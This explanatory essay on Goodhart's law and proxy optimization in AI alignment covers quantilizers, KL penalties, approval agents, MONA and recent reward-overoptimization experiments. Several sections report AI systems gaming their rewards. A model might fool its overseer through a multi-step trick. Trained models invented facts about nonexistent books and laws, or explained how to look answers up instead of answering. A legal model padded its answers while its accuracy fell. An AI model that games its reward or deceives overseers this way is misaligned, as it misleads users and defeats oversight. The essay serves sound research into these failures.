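Gordon Worley had objected in 2019 that mild optimization weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse without removing it. He didn't expect it to help unless it could put a finite limit on how far the result strays from V as optimization increases. He also doubted that such a weak optimizer could do much better than picking at random. The table above shows that it can, at least in a simple case. Gillen concedes that overrated plans will keep a slight advantage but argues that the problem needn't grow as the proxy improves. In the example with k, the largest possible average error, k/q, falls from 0.1 to 0.05. This seems like the kind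 of limit Worley asked for, although it depends on a trusted distribution and a correct k.

The quantilizer's guarantee covers whole plans, so an AI that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. On Arbital, Yudkowsky credits the design with progress on this problem, because its rule doesn't treat becoming a maximizer as equally acceptable. Gillen thinks it might still build one and suggests penalizing plans that gain unusual amounts of power. He also admits that people will be tempted to bypass the limits, because every small increase in optimization makes the AI more useful.

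Conservative strategies also reduce the search, by keeping the AI close to goals and methods that people have already approved. Developers of language models do something like this when they train a model to earn high rewards but penalize it for moving too far from a "base" model that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty may fail to restrain a very capable agent. A good predictor can't be sure what people would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to many strange actions, and the agent can take those actions with little penalty. They say today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice.

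The same problem affects quantilizers. Nobody has a complete list of the plans a competent person might choose, so the trusted distribution would probably come from a model that predicts people's choices. If the model greatly overestimates how often people choose disastrous plans, the guarantee becomes much weaker.

### Agents that don't maximize a score

Another possibility is to avoid maximizing altogether. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in a comment on the heroin story on Arbital. He argued that if people want to maximize something they can't define, they need a system that doesn't maximize anything they have defined.

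Christiano had in mind designs such as approval agents, which choose actions that an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky thought the real disagreement might be whether advanced AIs will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected they would, and he bet that approval agents would too once somebody worked out the details. An agent that looks for the action with the most approval is maximizing approval, and it might find an action that fools the overseer. Christiano wasn't sure they disagreed.

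*MONA* describes a modern method similar to the approval agent. An overseer judges each step by how good it looks for the future, and training ignores what the step later leads to, so the AI isn't rewarded for an early step that secretly sets up a trick several steps later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that this prevented such multi-step tricks in experiments with language model agents, but that researchers still need to find out how much it reduces performance. The method doesn't stop an AI from fooling the overseer in a single step.

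Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the picture of an agent searching through every possible plan for the highest score. He uses a raffle to show why such a search is foolish. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The other prizes are widgets worth 1 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. With these numbers, a winner who takes the prize with the highest estimate gets a widget 13% of the time if there are 10 widgets, 68% of the time if there are 100, and more than 99% of the time if there are 1,000.

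A sensible person who knew this wouldn't examine 1,000 widgets and trust the best-looking one. Turner argues that an intelligent AI could be just as sensible, because it can think about its own thinking, predict that a huge search would mislead it, and spend its time on something else.

He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child only wants his mother to rate his plans highly. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives better ratings to plans that involve the gym, so he spends more time there. Eventually he finds a meaningless sequence of scribbles and gestures that raises her rating to ten million. The other child wants to work hard. He may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool him, because being fooled would mean working less.

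Turner also points out that he cares about his brother, surely imperfectly, and doesn't expect that becoming much smarter would lead him to ruin his brother's life. If every imperfection in an agent's values led to disaster, he should expect that it would. This is a reasonable challenge to the strong claim, though it relies on Turner's prediction about a hypothetical version of himself. Nobody has yet shown how to ensure that an AI turns out like the second child.

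Yudkowsky argues that one maximizing stage anywhere in the AI's thinking is enough to defeat designs like these. The *Edge instantiation* page on LessWrong describes an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. One of the programs that suggests plans also minimizes its own use of disk space, so it suggests flooding the workshop, because that plan takes less space to describe. The rest of the AI accepts the plan, since a flooded workshop does contain a full cauldron. The example shows that a design can look mild from the outside and still produce extreme results. But this also requires the hidden stage to search widely and the plans it ranks highest to be bad. Picking the best of three ideas is maximizing too, but it isn't a wide search, and Turner's winner would almost always go home with the book if there were only two widgets.

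### Whether every imperfect repair fails

Yudkowsky makes much the same objection to most of these repairs, that the AI's search will find any flaw in them. The objection is useful because it suggests where to look for trouble, namely in the definition of T, the places where the AI is overconfident, and the boundary around approved plans. It is most convincing when the AI still maximizes after the repair. If T rates the heroin plan highest and such an AI knows T, it will choose that plan, however good T is elsewhere.

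The reply is weaker against a repair that limits the search. Suppose disastrous plans make up one in 10,000 of the trusted distribution instead of one in 100,000. The 1% quantilizer's worst case rises from one disaster in 1,000 choices to one in 100. That mistake is serious, but it raises the worst-case risk tenfold rather than making disaster certain. Yudkowsky partly accepts this point, writing that a version of mild optimization that works most of the time could prevent some failures. Showing that an imperfect repair fails requires knowing how large its flaw is and how much searching the AI still does, not just that a flaw exists.

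## When optimizing a proxy ends badly

On Arbital, Yudkowsky admits that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse have "not yet been written out in a convincing way", but he offers two clues.

In Garrabrant's case of two independent bell curves, an option's average V is half its U. An option with a U of 10 has an average V of 5, and one with a U of 20 has an average V of 10, so searching harder for a high U always raises the average V of the option found.

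The other clue is the AI that maximizes smiles. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only a 10⁻³⁰ fraction of the smiles that are possible. But a world chosen to maximize smiles would contain tiny molecular faces and no happiness. Yudkowsky guesses that in a case like this U has many peaks, with true happiness on one of them and the highest peak somewhere else.

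### Garrabrant's mechanisms

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes three mechanisms. One is "regressing to the mean", in which a high score is partly luck, as in the normal case. This mechanism supports only the modest claim.

Garrabrant calls the next mechanism "optimizing away the correlation". In his example, the proxy U matches V everywhere except at U's top score of 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between U and V is about 0.994, but a hard search picks the option with the highest U, which has the worst V, over the other thousand options.

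He also gives a more realistic version, in which U and V are normal and correlated but only some combinations are possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.8 and U² + V² must be less than 25. Average V is 2.4 for options with a U of 3 and 2.6 for those with a U of 4, but only 0.9 for those with a U of 4.9. It falls towards 0 as U approaches 5, because the limit on U² + V² rules out higher values of V. Only about five possible options in a million have a U above 4, so ordinary experience would give little warning of the drop.

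The remaining mechanism, "adversarial correlations", needs a second agent with other goals. For example, a programmer who is paid by the line but wants more free time might write a script that generates useless code. Such an agent only has to ruin the correlation at the top of U, where the selection happens. Garrabrant thinks this is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

At the end of 2017 he replaced the list with a taxonomy of four types, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, developed into a paper. His examples come from basketball:

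| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for U also selects for error | A random seven-foot person probably plays worse than the best player, who is shorter |
| Extremal | The link between U and V breaks at extreme values of U | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising U doesn't raise V, because U was never a cause of V | Somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
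| Adversarial | Other people fake a high U for their own ends | Aspiring players lie about their height |

The smiling faces are an extremal failure. Garrabrant considered regressional failure the most benign of the four types, and in the normal case it is. It can be much worse when extreme errors are common.

### When extreme errors are common

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa quote Yudkowsky's admission and try to supply some of the missing conditions. They assume that U is V plus an independent error, and model optimization as requiring U to be at least t, with t rising without limit. The effect on average V depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

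The table below compares two kinds of error when V is standard normal (mean 0 and standard deviation 1). One error is also standard normal. The other follows a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, so extreme values are much more common. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, and a Cauchy error about once in 32. The figures are calculated here from Thomas and Kwa's set-up.

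| Option's score (U) | Average V with normal errors | Average V with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a V of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two fairly unusual values are much more likely together than one extremely unusual value. With Cauchy errors, a single huge error is a more likely explanation, so a high score is almost no evidence about V. Selecting a little for high scores still helps, but selecting harder undoes the gain.

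Thomas and Kwa prove that average V ends up exactly where it would be with no selection under these conditions:

- V has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential". Roughly, when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible.
- Extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(error > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

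They also prove an opposite result, that average V rises without limit if V has a finite average and no upper bound, and if P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to 0 as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet this last condition, and so do errors that can't exceed some fixed size.

A reader objected to calling the bad case "catastrophic", since getting no benefit from optimization only puts you back where you started. One of the authors replied that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill completely, and that a random plan from a superintelligent AI might well be a global catastrophe. The reader has a point, because the theorem proves only half of the strong claim, that the chosen option is worth little compared with its proxy score. When the errors are independent, selection can never make average V worse than random.

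The follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), applies this to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its base model. Developers usually base the penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The paper proves that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

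For example, suppose one answer in a billion gets a mistaken reward of a million. If training makes such answers appear once in 10,000, the average reward rises by about 100. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.001, whereas always picking the best of 256 answers can raise it to about 4.5. The model behaves as before 99.99% of the time, so it is no more useful than the base model despite its much higher average reward. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not whether training finds one.

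But if errors are light-tailed and independent of V, relaxing the penalty raises V without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, models trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, but the errors probably aren't independent of V, so relaxing the penalty may not keep raising V.

### When errors depend on the true value

Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* criticized its independence assumption. One pointed out that a human judge would give a high rating to a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation, and that this kind of error is nothing like random noise. Thomas and Kwa had already listed the assumption as unrealistic, since complicated plans are likely to have bigger effects and to be harder to judge.

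The assumption is hard to relax. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. An option that scores 10 is then worth 2 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth 20. Now improve the proxy by removing all error from options with a V above 1 or below −1. An option that scores 10 is now worth only about 0.6 on average. An option with a V above 1 can score 10 only if it is worth 10, which almost never happens, while one with a V between −1 and 1 can still score 10 through error. As the score rises, average V goes to 1, because options with a V just below 1 need the least error to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, say that it goes to 0, but their point still holds, because the more accurate proxy replaced unlimited gains with almost none.

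Dependent errors can also make the harmful half of the strong claim true. In another of Thomas and Kwa's examples, U scores good options correctly, and its errors on bad ones average zero. An option worth −10 has an error of +110 or −110 with equal probability, so it scores 100 or −120. Options worth 100 are so rare that an option scoring 100 is almost certainly worth −10. An option scoring 10,000 is almost certainly worth −100. Searching harder therefore gives a worse result, even though U is unbiased at every level of V.

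Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases with dependence. In the first, V and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high scores,

average V ≈ U × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, which guarantees that this fraction is positive. More generally, a + c is the covariance between U and V, so with normal distributions, harder selection keeps raising V whenever the two are positively correlated to begin with. They call this "benign" because V keeps rising even though U becomes useless for telling the highest-scoring options apart.

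In the other case, V can't fall below 0 and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly where V is small. Selecting for U then drives V towards 0. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the error has lighter tails. A tenfold rise in the score cuts average V about a hundredfold in one setting, and ten-thousandfold in another with lighter tails. So someone optimizing a proxy needs to know which options have large errors, not just that such errors are rare.

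### Proxies that leave something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proposed a different kind of model, in which U omits something that matters rather than containing random errors. The philosopher Sven Neth both criticizes and repairs their model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

The world in this model has several features, and V rises whenever any of them does. U depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing U pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level. If any resources still supported an omitted feature, moving them to a measured one would raise U. The result formalizes Russell's point about edge instantiation.

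Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. V is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a V of 6.64. If U measures only happiness, maximizing it leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a V of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, where V was 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, where V was 4.

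So losing an omitted feature isn't always bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to identify when it is bad with a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of V, the feasible worlds that reach that level form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on features are ignored. They prove that under this condition maximizing U can do arbitrarily great damage if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

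Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the proviso may be false. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet the world that started with 2 of each ends up better off, because beauty can't fall below 0. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any V that has a worst possible value. If V is squeezed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of worlds, Compactness fails, though maximizing happiness is as bad an idea as before.

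Neth suggests two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best possible world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature. Maximizing U then misses the best possible world.
- **Actual Balance:** today's world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every possible world with the minimum of that feature is worse than today's. Maximizing U then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

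The world with 3 of each feature meets Actual Balance, since no world without beauty has a V above 4.25, but the world with 2 of each does not meet it.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It is the assumption that losing a certain feature entirely would be a net loss, and under the theorem, maximizing U will lose that feature. The result is still an improvement on "imperfect proxies are dangerous", because people can ask what a particular proxy leaves out and whether they would accept losing all of it. Smiles, for example, leave out nearly everything people value, and people would not accept losing it all.

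The result has other limits. It describes the end of the process, not how soon V starts to fall, and it requires an optimizer strong enough to reach the maximum of U. One remedy Neth considers is "chill optimization", a relative of mild optimization, which means pursuing the proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether V is rising or falling. Recent experiments with language models have used much the same procedure.

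### Experiments with language models

In the classic experiment, published in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimized a language model's answers against a learned reward model. The reward kept rising, while a "gold" measure of quality rose and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened both when they trained the model and when they picked the best-scoring of many answers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold measure was also a reward model, kept fixed and standing in for human labels.

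That curve is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Picking the highest-scoring answer then does no harm, because the ranking is still correct. Three experiments from 2026 show how much the outcome varies.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using its own grades of the stories as the proxy. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's grades raised them by 39 points out of 100. Training on Qwen3-8B's grades also raised the expert's grades at first, but the expert's grades began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even stopping near the peak captured only about 3 of the possible 39 points (8%). When Claude Haiku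 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, the same procedure captured about 7 of a possible 18 points (39%).

This goes beyond the modest claim, since more optimization made the work worse. A fall from the peak doesn't by itself make the stories worthless, but they came closer to worthless in one run with a more carefully instructed grader. Around step 700 of that run, the expert's grades dropped sharply as the stories became extremely long and began switching languages. The expert's grades were an imperfect measure too, and Ye and Benton had to cut off training on them because the model's outputs eventually lost their variety.

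They got much better results by repeatedly retraining the grader on fresh feedback from the expert. For stories, retraining recovered the full gain with a third as many expert grades. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise found that the problem shrinks when developers keep retraining the reward model, though the improvement levels off after about three rounds.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau where Ye and Benton found a fall. They trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps, with a KL penalty, against reward models built from the same two families. The average of two larger reward models served as the gold measure. They then calculated how much of the rise in the proxy had no matching rise in the gold measure:

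unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold measure) / (gain in proxy)

The share ranged from 41% to 66% across the four pairings. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold measure stopped improving but hardly fell, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. This experiment therefore supports only the modest claim about average quality. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse.

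Although average quality held steady, some results were bad. Neither kind of reward model checked facts. The Qwen version favored confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before this training. The Llama version favored answers that looked diligent, and models trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. One of these models answered 35% of a set of simple factual questions correctly before the training, but afterwards it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered. For anyone who wants facts, this result bears out the strong claim.

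*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward got worse at its main task, losing 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. In a smaller test, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps, while the proxy reward rose. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and filled up with citations and legal jargon.
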